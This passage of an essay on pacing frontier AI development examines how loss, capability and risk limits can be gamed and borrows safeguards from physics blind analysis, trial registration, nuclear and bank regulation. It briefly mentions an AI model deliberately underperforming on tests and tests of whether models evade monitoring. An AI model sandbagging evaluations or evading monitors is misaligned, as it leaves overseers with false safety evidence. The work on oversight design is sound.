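A lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, meaning the models were as uncertain as if choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments at the first loss and 2.1 at the second.

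Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. In a second essay, on November 30, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. The Rupture Brief points out that neither essay provides for outside checks, and that OpenAI measures its loss on its own private code.

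Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but objected that loss ignores reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, developers reward a model for good outputs, such as correct answers or working code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

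| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A company that already relied heavily on reinforcement learning would lose less from such a limit, so the choice of measure would affect competitors differently.

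Kaplan's other objection is that the measure is easy to game. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. For example, it could flatten the model's predictions, making every probability less extreme. The possible next text fragments would keep the same ranking, so the model's first choice would never change, and the company could reverse the flattening later.

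A loss of 0.76 means the model gives the correct fragment a typical probability of 47 percent, and a loss of 0.80 means 45 percent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, lowering the typical probability from 47 to 45 percent would be enough to hide about three months of progress.

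Companies also split text into fragments differently, which *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) lists among the reasons their scores are hard to compare. If a company changed its software so that each fragment held 20 percent more text, a model that compressed the text equally well would have a 20 percent higher loss. A loss of 0.76 would become 0.91, which would cancel about two thirds of OpenAI's improvement since GPT-3.5. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, but each company could still choose which text to use. The post still supports publishing the scores, because they can show how fast one company's models are improving even if they can't be compared with a competitor's.

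Kaplan could find the first flaw because OpenAI had published figures for its models, but METR needed unpublished documents to find the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey. The dispute supports the view that numbers make errors easier to catch, even though the number in question would be a poor limit by itself.

### Limits that are harder to game

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company that had to stay within limits on all three would gain little by gaming one. But each measure still involves choices. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of tests, so somebody has to choose the subset. If companies measured the speed-up by asking their staff,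 METR's doubts about such surveys would apply again.

A limit on computing power would leave less room for argument about test results. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They expect companies to relabel that work, so they prefer a definition of it that includes some harmless work over one that misses dangerous work. Counting everything a company does would be simplest and leave nothing to relabel, but it would also restrict safety research.

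A limit that is hard to game can still be badly matched to the danger. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. All of those models would have met a limit of 10^26 operations per model, even if Anthropic had reported every operation honestly.

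## Blind analysis and methods fixed in advance

Somebody has to choose how to measure whatever a limit applies to, and usually knows which choices would help keep the result within the limit. Physicists and medical researchers have tried to remove that knowledge. In a blind analysis, a computer or a colleague hides the result from the analysts until they have fixed their method. With a pre-specified method, the analysts write down their scenarios, data, models and reporting rules before anyone knows the result.

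### How physicists hide an answer

In 1932 the physicist Frank Dunnington published a measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio. He warned that it was easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value" by looking for corrections that moved the result in the desired direction. His calculation depended on an angle in his apparatus, so he asked his machinist to make it close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. Klein and Roodman recount in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2005) that he avoided learning the true angle until he had finished the rest of the work.

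Klein and Roodman looked for the bias he described in more than 80 later measurements of four quantities, such as the average lifetime of a neutron. They divided each measurement's distance from the modern value by its stated error, squared the results, and added them up. The total should have been about 82, but it was 250. When they replaced the modern value with the average published before each measurement, the total was 131. The measurements therefore agreed better with what physicists already believed than with the modern values. Shared faults in equipment could also explain this, and Klein and Roodman chose the four quantities themselves, so they treat the evidence as circumstantial.

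The likely cause is selective checking, which may also have lowered the estimate for Watts Bar. According to PsyPost's *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research*, the cosmologist Saul Perlmutter thinks people tend to look for errors in an analysis only when the result surprises them. Small adjustments can also add up. In an example from Klein and Roodman, physicists apply ten selection rules in turn to 2,500 events. Each rule should keep 90 percent of the events left, for a final count of about 872. If the physicists set each rule while watching the count, and each keeps 1 percent more events than it should, about 963 remain. The excess of 91 is three times the usual random variation, so it could look like the first sign of a discovery.

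The KTeV experiment, which measured a slight difference between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons, used a hidden offset to prevent this. Two earlier experiments had disagreed, and theorists' predictions ranged from a few parts in 10,000 to about 15. KTeV's software showed the physicists only an altered result:

displayed result = (+1 or −1) × true result + C

The software chose the sign and the number C at random and kept both secret. Suppose that the sign was minus, C was 43 and the true result was 20, all in parts per 10,000. The screen would show 43 minus 20, or 23. If the physicists made a correction that raised the true result to 22, the screen would show 21. They could see that the correction changed the result by 2, which they needed to know, but not whether it brought the result closer to anyone's prediction. They had to reveal the sign early to finish studying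 their errors, but they kept C secret until a week before they announced the result.

Other experiments require different ways of hiding the result. Physicists at Brookhaven needed two frequencies to measure the magnetism of the muon, a particle like the electron but heavier. A separate group measured each frequency, with its own hidden offset, so neither group could work out the answer alone. The result at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory depended on a count of events, so physicists there mixed an unknown number of imitation events with the real ones.

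Stanford News (2015) reports that Perlmutter and Robert MacCoun, a social psychologist, have urged scientists in other fields to adopt blind analysis. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains that blind analysis needs only a data manager who disguises the data and an analyst who settles the method before seeing the real outcome.

### What changed when researchers had to register

Researchers running a drug trial can measure deaths, blood pressure and many other outcomes, then report whichever improved. If they test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant benefit is 1 − 0.975^20, or 40 percent. A 1997 American law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers have to name their main outcome in advance.

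Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials showed a significant benefit on another cardiovascular outcome. If researchers had been free to call that the main outcome, they could have reported success in about half of the later trials, not far below the 57 percent for the earlier trials.

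Because registration and the year 2000 coincide exactly, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around then. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, so new treatments had less room to help, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. The main outcomes also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the thickness of an artery wall, which are probably easier to improve than survival. The change in outcomes explains only part of the gap, because among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack or stroke, 7 of 14 early ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

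Some of the registrations also came late. Twelve of the 25 later trials had received funding before the 1997 law, so some researchers may already have had data when they registered their main outcome. The figure of 2 in 25 may be unusually low, since *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin rightly do not claim that registration caused the decline, but their finding about the other outcomes makes it a likely contributor.

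Psychologists register studies in two ways. In ordinary preregistration, researchers post a dated plan before collecting data. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as *Practical routes to preregistration* describes. Researchers may then make only minor changes to the plan, with the editors' approval, but they may add unplanned analyses at the end. Three comparisons gave very different results. Scheel and colleagues, in *An Excess of Positive Results*, checked the first hypothesis in each of a set of psychology papers. *Registered reports* counted significant tests in parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 studies that had ordinary preregistration with 193 similar studies without it.

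| Share of positive results | Registered | Not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Registered reports in psychology | 44% | 96% |
| Registered reports in parapsychology | 8% | 28% |
| Ordinary preregistration in psychology | 69% | 68% |

The gap in the first row probably overstates how much registration changes analysts' behaviour. A registered report also stops journals from rejecting papers with disappointing results, and researchers may prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt. Parapsychology is a better test of false positives because the effects most likely don't exist. Chance alone would make about 5 percent of tests significant, which is close to the registered rate of 8 percent.

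Ordinary preregistration made no difference to the share of positive results. Journals could still reject studies with negative results, and researchers may not have followed their plans closely. The comparison could also hide a benefit, because van den Akker and colleagues counted only planned hypotheses in the preregistered studies but almost every reported test in the others, including minor ones that may be less likely to succeed. Still, the result should make regulators cautious, because a company that posts its own plan is doing something like ordinary preregistration. Getting the stronger protection of a registered report would require someone outside the company to approve the plan and any changes to it.

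### A blind test on reactor crews

Nuclear analysts have tested some of their methods by making predictions before seeing the outcome. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a risk assessment that estimates how often operators will make mistakes. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) summarizes a study in which 13 teams of analysts predicted how 14 crews of licensed operators would handle accidents in a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. The accidents were a burst steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater, each with a simple version and a harder one with misleading or missing instrument readings.

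The crews didn't know in advance what would happen in the simulator. The simulator staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the people judging the predictions reviewed them before learning how the crews had done. This kept anyone from interpreting an ambiguous performance or prediction to make the two agree.

All 14 crews found and isolated the burst tube in the simple version, but seven failed to meet the criteria for doing so in the harder one. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, a later paper on the study, reports that many teams predicted failure probabilities for the hardest tasks that were below the range the crews' results supported. Even without the highest and lowest predictions, estimates for the same task differed by a factor of 30 to 100 in the burst-tube scenarios and about 10 in the loss-of-feedwater scenarios.

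Some predictions were too pessimistic. Every crew that missed the first deadline for starting emergency cooling still started it before the core would have been damaged, but many teams had assumed that such a crew would be more likely to miss the next deadline too. No method's estimates were consistently high or low, and the NRC warns regulators against assuming that a particular method always gives a cautious figure.

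None of the teams had a limit to meet, so the spread shows how much freedom analysts have in modelling, but not how they would use it to meet one. An owner who could choose a method separately for each task, after seeing the results, could pick the lowest estimate every time. Fixing one method in advance would prevent that, but it wouldn't correct the teams' tendency to underestimate failure rates on the hardest tasks. The test also provides little information about easy tasks, because a task that none of 14 crews fails could still have a true failure rate as high as 19 percent.

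Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, had several teams use each method to separate the method's effect from the analyst's. Teams using the same method still got different answers. For the easiest task, for example, two teams made no allowance for operators noticing and correcting their own mistakes, while a third team using the same method did. A plan that only names a method can therefore leave the analyst a lot of freedom, so it also has to specify how to apply the method.

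### Structured judgement about earthquakes

Analysts can't test predictions of very rare earthquakes in a simulator. In the 1980s, two major studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States reached very different results, partly because they handled expert opinion differently. The NRC, the US Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, who had earlier helped review the Reactor Safety Study.

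Under the committee's 1997 guidelines, experts have to evaluate all the available data and models, not just defend their own theories, and then represent the range of views that well-informed specialists could justify. In the most thorough versions of the process, reviewers follow the work from the beginning instead of waiting for the final report. The experts hold workshops on the data, competing models, and how their preliminary judgements affect the calculated hazard.

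The last workshop does the reverse of blinding, because experts see the calculated hazard before they commit to their answers. This helps them find mistakes and concentrate on the judgements that matter most, but it also shows them which judgement to change if they want a lower hazard. For a risk estimate that has to meet a limit, it would be safer to keep the early reviewers and the duty to represent other specialists' views, but withhold the calculated total until the experts' answers are final.

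### A procedure for an AI risk estimate

AI researchers have used parts of these methods. The researchers who ran the randomized trial of AI help in the laboratory registered it in advance. Anthropic set conditions beforehand for its trial with 20 biologists. Both trials tested what people can do with a model's help, without producing a full estimate of risk.

Researchers who do estimate AI risk often lack a fixed method for choosing the inputs. Anterola and colleagues suggest replacing the illustrative values in their cyber model with data and with estimates from a protocol called IDEA, in which experts give estimates, discuss them, and then estimate again. They also want companies to share a measurement procedure and a unit of harm chosen in advance. This fits established practice, since Ziosi and colleagues describe standards in which an organisation decides the scope of a risk assessment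 and the criteria for accepting a risk before it analyses anything. A company could combine these ideas in the following order:

1. Before testing its model, the company writes a plan. The plan fixes the scenarios, the tests and how hard testers will try, the expert panel, the rule for combining the experts' answers, and the figure the company will report, such as the mean. A regulator approves the plan and keeps a dated copy.
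2. A coordinator who doesn't work for the company divides the calculation among separate groups of experts. One group might estimate how many people would attempt an attack, and another how often they would succeed. No group sees the other groups' answers or the total.
3. The coordinator runs the software on invented numbers so that the analysts can fix mistakes before a real total exists.
4. The coordinator enters the experts' answers and calculates the total once.
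5. The company publishes that total. If it later changes anything, it publishes the change, the reason and the effect on the total.

The experts can make their estimates without knowing how capable the model is. SaferAI's experts estimated an attacker's chance of success for AI models of different abilities. A panel could do the same for ten levels of ability, and the coordinator could then use the estimates for the level the model reaches in tests. This is similar to hiding the answer during a physics analysis, because the experts would commit to their judgements before they knew which ones would be used.

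A limit set by law would be public, so the coordinator couldn't hide it, but hiding the total would still make it harder to aim for the limit. In the invented example from earlier, the analyst saw that the first estimate was twice the limit and lowered each of four inputs by 17 percent. If she couldn't see the total and thought it might be ten times the limit, she would have to lower each input by 44 percent to be confident of passing, which reviewers would be more likely to notice.

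The published changes might look like this for an estimate that has to stay below 0.01 added attacks per year. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | Added attacks per year |
|---|---|
| First total | 0.020 |
| Add a type of attack that the plan left out | 0.024 |
| Remove attackers whom two groups both counted | 0.018 |
| Use new data on how much misuse the safeguards miss | 0.009 |

All of these changes could be legitimate, but reviewers can see that the estimate passes only because of the new data on safeguards, so they know to check that data. Klein and Roodman recommend a similar rule in physics. They see no reason to publish a result that the researchers know is wrong just because the analysis was blind, but they want the paper to state which steps came after the researchers saw the answer. One group testing the law of gravity published its blind measurement even though it later improved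 the analysis, and published the improvements separately.

### Ways the procedure could fail

In most physics experiments, an analyst can't tell from a correction alone whether it will move the result closer to the expected value. KTeV ensured this by using a random sign. The direction can't be hidden for most parts of an AI risk estimate, because everyone knows that fewer attackers or better safeguards mean less risk. If four groups of experts each want the model to pass, and each sets its factor 17 percent too low, the product falls by more than half, even though nobody has seen it or coordinated with another group. The choice of experts therefore matters as much as what they can see.

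Blinding can work better for the tests themselves. If some people write plans for an experiment with a model's help and others write them without it, a coordinator can remove the labels and mix the plans before sending them to graders. A grader who wants the model to look harmless then doesn't know which plans to mark down. This would fail if graders could recognize the model's writing style.

Sticking too closely to a plan can also make researchers miss something important. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team was looking for a rare decay of a particle called the pion. An earlier experiment had led them to expect at most about one such decay in a million, so they concentrated on removing unwanted events. When they heard that another laboratory had found the decay about a hundred times more often, they looked again, and it was "right there". The equivalent mistake for AI would be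 leaving out a new type of attack because it wasn't in the plan. Outside specialists could look for missing scenarios before the coordinator calculates the total, because afterwards a company with a high estimate has more reason to look for scenarios to remove than to add.

Blinding also does not correct an error that everyone shares, such as low test scores from a model that deliberately performed badly. The analysts who underestimated the tasks that the reactor crews found hardest were blind to the outcome too.

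A company could bias the plan before filing it by privately running the whole calculation several ways and submitting the version with the lowest total. Requiring the plan before the company finishes training the model would make this harder, but the company would still know its previous model's results. If one hacking test had produced a low risk estimate for that model and another a high one, the company could choose the first test for the next model without having run either on it. A regulator could require both tests and a rule for combining their results.

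A dated plan would at least let outsiders answer some questions they can't answer now. If Anthropic had filed its new threshold for the virology trial with a third party beforehand, the date would show that it hadn't chosen the threshold after seeing the results. Companies should also plan for what happens when a test becomes too easy, as Cybench did within a year, because a company choosing a replacement in a hurry will probably know how its model does on each candidate.

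## Independent estimates, penalties and the wording of the limit

Hiding the total from a panel of experts helps little if every member wants the estimate to pass. A regulator can also get an estimate from people with no stake in a low number, penalize wrong estimates, or word the limit so that an optimistic guess isn't enough to meet it.

### The regulator's own reactor models

The NRC has its own risk model of every operating reactor, called a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model. Lochbaum compares these models to radar guns and the owners' studies to speedometers. For serious violations, the NRC's figures have been much higher than the owners'.

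*Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2017) reports that in 2016 a committee of senior NRC managers, worried about the cost of the agency's own risk models, asked staff to look at alternatives. One option was to accept the reactor owners' results, but the committee dropped it because it would compromise the agency's independence. Another was to buy the owners' software and run their models at the NRC. Staff estimated that this would cost between $6.5 million and $16.9 million in 2019, compared with $5.4 million for the agency's own models. The agency therefore kept its own models, which cost about $50,000 a year for each of the country's roughly 100 reactors.

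The NRC's estimates are not fully independent, because the agency compares each of its models with the owner's and examines the differences. This helps both sides find mistakes. But an owner has reason to object when the NRC's figure is too high and little reason when it is too low, so repeated comparisons could move the NRC's model closer to the owner's. NRC staff told the inspector general that most disagreements come from assumptions and inputs, not from the models themselves. The agency can safely use an owner's piping layout, but it should be more cautious about adopting the owner's estimates of how often operators make mistakes.

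Independence can also leave a regulator ignorant of how plants work. In 1993 B. John Garrick, the president of an engineering consultancy, reviewed a draft guide for NRC staff. *First Report of the NRC PRA External Review Group* (Weeks, 1993) reprints his comments. Garrick complained that the NRC behaved as if there were "no industry out there", perhaps because it was obsessed with conflicts of interest. He thought the draft put too much emphasis on statistics and too little on how plants work and get into trouble. He wanted the regulator's risk experts to work first at a plant or for an experienced consultancy. They would learn more about reactors that way, but they might also pick up the shared sympathies that worry Downer and Ramana.

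A regulator's independence also depends on politics. The NRC is revising 47 regulations and its oversight processes under an executive order. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators questioned whether the agency had properly considered the combined effect of these changes on safety and independent oversight. They also asked for the formal objections that NRC staff had filed. John Ma used the same kind of document to criticize the AP1000's shield building.

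### Peer reviewers whom the owner approves

The NRC relies on peer review for most of an owner's risk study. Under the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), reviewers can check a study against a standard written by two engineering societies. NRC staff then don't need to examine the whole study in depth and can concentrate on its key assumptions and the weaknesses the reviewers reported. Reviewers should not assess work they or their direct supervisors did or oversaw.

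The standard specifies what a study must include but not how to do it, which leaves analysts a lot of modelling freedom. In 2000 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards expected such a standard to make results depend less on which team did the analysis. That may have happened, but the later simulator studies of reactor crews found that analysis teams could get different answers even when they used the same method.

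Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020), the industry's guidance for advanced reactors, the owner and the team leader also choose the reviewers together, and the owner has final approval. The reviewers should come from power companies, reactor vendors and contractors. They may work at another of the owner's plants or for a contractor doing other work for the owner. The institute's reason is that complete independence can be hard to combine with enough expertise.

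A reviewer from another power company may expect its own study to come up for review, and a contractor may want more work. The auditors Moore and colleagues studied were more lenient towards a client even though they had no money at stake. Peer reviewers are probably better at finding a wrong equation than at resisting an optimistic judgement. If the regulator chose the reviewers and billed the owner, it could use the same experts without letting the owner pick the friendliest ones.

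### Charging banks for bad forecasts

Bank regulators can penalize wrong estimates because they find out quickly which ones are wrong. Under international rules published by the Bank for International Settlements, regulators count on how many of 250 days a bank lost more than its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on 1 percent of days. The count sets a multiplier, and a higher multiplier requires the bank to hold more capital.

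| Days on which losses exceeded the forecast | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 2.00 |

An accurate model should have about 2.5 days a year when losses exceed the forecast, but it can have more by chance. BIS calculates that it will have exactly five in 6.7 percent of samples, and the same formula gives an 11 percent chance of five or more, which is enough for a penalty. If losses exceed the forecast on 2 percent of days, the chance of a penalty is 56 percent, and at 3 percent of days it is 87 percent. One year of trading is therefore enough to catch most models whose forecasts are exceeded three times as often as they should be.

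Whether honesty pays is another matter. Suppose that a bank's capital requirement is its reported risk times the multiplier, and that its daily results follow a bell curve. If the bank reports 20 percent less risk than it should, its losses will exceed the forecast on 3.1 percent of days, and its average multiplier will rise from 1.53 to 1.84:

new requirement ÷ honest requirement = 0.8 × 1.84 ÷ 1.53 = 0.96

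The penalty offsets most of the gain, but the bank still saves 4 percent. If it reports half its true risk, it will almost always get the maximum multiplier of 2.00 and save about a third. A bank already at the maximum faces no further penalty for more bad days. The multiplier therefore works only if regulators also stop banks from using very bad models. Ten or more bad days should give regulators grounds to intervene, since BIS says this result "almost certainly indicates a problem".

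Another rule, the output floor, limits what a bank can gain from its own models, however wrong they are. Under the BIS rules, the risk total that determines a bank's capital can't be less than 72.5 percent of the result from the regulators' standard formula. In the BIS timetable, the floor is 65 percent in 2026 and reaches 72.5 percent in 2028. Some countries may apply it less widely. According to *Basel III*, a summary by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, the proposed American rules would not apply the floor to trading risk where banks may still use their own models.

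Suppose the standard formula gives 100 and an accurate model would give 90. A bank that wants a lower number can still go down to the floor of 72.5, 19 percent below the accurate figure. Correcting the German banks' estimates would have raised the capital for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 percent, so a bank could understate its capital by that much and stay above the floor. The floor is also unfair to some honest banks. If an accurate model gives 60, the bank must still hold capital for 72.5.

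### Three divided by n

Counting bad days works for trading because each year has 250 trading days on which the risk estimate could prove wrong. Catastrophes are too rare for this method. By a simple rule, for example, supporting the NRC's goal would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident.

If an event happens at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which an empty record would have only a 5 percent chance:

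e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3/n

| Years without an event | Highest rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 in 10 per year |
| 100 | 3 in 100 per year |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 per year |

A single event raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so it would take some 47,000 years with only one event to support a rate of 1 in 10,000. A hundred reactors add a hundred reactor-years to the record every year, but the record for a worldwide AI catastrophe grows by only one year per year. AI models also change so fast that evidence from ten years ago would be of little use in judging current ones.

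A penalty that applies only after a catastrophe is a weak deterrent, because a company that exceeds the limit is unlikely to face it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year and a company's true risk is ten times that. The company has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and therefore without a penalty. If one does happen, the company may be unable to pay, or there may be nobody left to collect.

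Regulators could instead penalize wrong forecasts of frequent events. For example, a company might assume that its safeguards miss 1 percent of attempts to misuse its model. If outside testers made 300 attempts and none succeeded, the upper bound would be 3/300, or 1 percent, which would support the assumption. If the true figure were 3 percent, the chance that all 300 attempts failed would be about 1 in 9,000. Real attackers may be more inventive than the testers, and the test can't show how many attackers there are or whether the company has left out a scenario. But it would check one of the inputs that a company can most easily bias in its own favour.

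A version of the output floor might also work for AI, because a floor doesn't require any catastrophes to have happened. A regulator could publish a standard risk calculation with fixed inputs and refuse to accept any estimate below 72.5 percent of its result. In the invented example from earlier, the analyst lowered an estimate from 0.02 to 0.0095 attacks per year to meet a limit of 0.01. If the standard calculation also gave 0.02, the regulator would accept nothing below 0.0145, which is above the limit, so the model would fail. But nobody has a standard calculation of AI risk that deserves this much trust, and companies would have a strong incentive to lobby over its inputs.

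### Deciding on the estimate and its uncertainty together

In July 1991, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote to the agency's chairman about the agency's careless use of risk estimates. The committee included Harold Lewis, who had led the 1978 review of the Reactor Safety Study. In the letter, which Weeks reprints, the committee complained that staff quoted core damage probabilities to three significant figures, although even the first figure was rarely accurate enough to play an important role in a decision. When the committee asked how uncertain the numbers were, it got poor answers, "some perhaps invented on the spot".

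Staff were also comparing these estimates with thresholds as if the uncertainty didn't matter. The committee called the uncertainty "just as important a number as the probability itself". It proposed that the NRC choose how confident it wanted to be and use both numbers to decide whether a plant met that standard.

The choice can reverse a decision. This table compares two invented plants under a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year. The uncertainty about each plant's risk is lognormal, with a log-scale standard deviation of 1 for plant A and 0.2 for plant B.

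| Core damage frequency, per 10,000 reactor-years | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 95th percentile | 2.6 | 0.97 |
| Chance that the true risk is over the limit | 24% | 4% |

Both plants meet a limit on the median or the mean, and plant A looks safer by the median. If the regulator wants to be 95 percent confident that a plant's risk is below the limit, only plant B passes.

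The committee also suggested taking account of the cost of wrong decisions, and this gives a way to choose the confidence level. Suppose that approving a plant that is over the limit is k times as bad as refusing one that is under it. If p is the chance that the plant is over the limit, the regulator should approve it when:

p × k < 1 − p, so p < 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Requiring 95 percent confidence therefore means treating a wrong approval as 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If a wrong approval is 99 times as bad, the regulator needs 99 percent confidence, and plant B fails too. For an AI model that might kill millions of people, even 99 percent confidence may be too low a requirement.

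An owner can meet a limit on the 95th percentile by learning more about the plant, a good incentive that a limit on the median doesn't provide. But an owner can also meet it by claiming to know more than it does. If the analyst for plant A narrowed the standard deviation from 1 to 0.42 without changing the median, the 95th percentile would fall to the limit. Analysts often state their uncertainty too narrowly even when they have nothing to gain from it, as Rasmussen's team did in 1975. The regulator could set a minimum standard deviation, based on how far independent teams differ in estimating the same risk. With a minimum of 0.8, a plant would need a median of at most 0.27 in 10,000 to pass.

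This approach also requires realistic inputs. The committee found that NRC staff usually put cautious assumptions into the risk calculation and then made a cautious decision on the result. It warned that this could waste resources or lead to "self-deception", because nobody would know how much caution the final number contained. The committee wanted analysts to use realistic inputs and regulators to add any caution when they made the decision, much as Nichols and Zeckhauser had proposed for cancer risks. An owner whose estimate was over the limit could then not lower it by replacing cautious inputs with realistic ones.

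The committee's criticism of a proposed rule on renewing reactor licences was less convincing. The rule let owners use a risk study to add items to the list for later review but never to remove them, which the committee called "a one-way sieve". The committee objected that another proposed rule let risk studies relax requirements as well as tighten them. The one-way rule may have wasted effort on harmless parts, but it also meant that owners had nothing to gain from a low estimate.

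### Who has to prove what about an AI model

The same choice of wording arises with capability limits. Anterola and colleagues propose that a company add safeguards once its model's rate of completing the 32-step attack on a simulated network is distinguishable from zero. They would fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, and apply the rule to the lower end of the confidence interval so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. But they chose a Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever at least one attempt succeeds, so a single success would still trigger the rule.

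A rule based on the lower end also requires somebody to show that the model is dangerous. A model that completes the attack 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts, in which case it would need no extra safeguards. If the rule instead required the upper end to be below 5 percent, the company would have to show that the model was safe, which would take about 60 attempts without a success. The company would then want more testing, whereas under the original wording every extra attempt is another chance to trigger the rule.

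### Who checks an AI company

All of these rules need somebody outside the company to run or check the tests. Anterola and colleagues think outsiders can already verify part of their proposed limit, but they think nobody can enforce it. Enforcement would require a body that can demand a company's records and penalize unsupported claims about its safeguards, and no existing law provides one for a limit shared by all companies.

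In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Evaluators on the premises could see unfinished models and abandoned tests, which would make it much harder for a company to show them only its best result. But they would also spend every day with the people they were assessing, so their independence would depend largely on who hired them and whether the company could have them removed.

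Outside evaluators currently depend heavily on the companies' cooperation. METR needed unpublished documents to show how weak Anthropic's staff survey was, and it had no power to make the company correct its report. An evaluator that needs early access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, and a further reason if the company pays it. METR resisted this pressure in its review, but other evaluators might not.

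Evaluators also depend on what employees are free to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

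Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee could mishandle them while talking to an evaluator. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the company itself wrote the policies, investigated the breach and chose the punishment. Other employees may now tell evaluators less than the policies allow, to be safe. A law could set out what evaluators are entitled to know and protect employees who tell them.

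The government could also choose the evaluators and charge the companies for the evaluations. The NRC already recovers part of its costs through fees on the companies it licenses, and a reactor owner that dislikes the NRC's estimate can't hire a different regulator.
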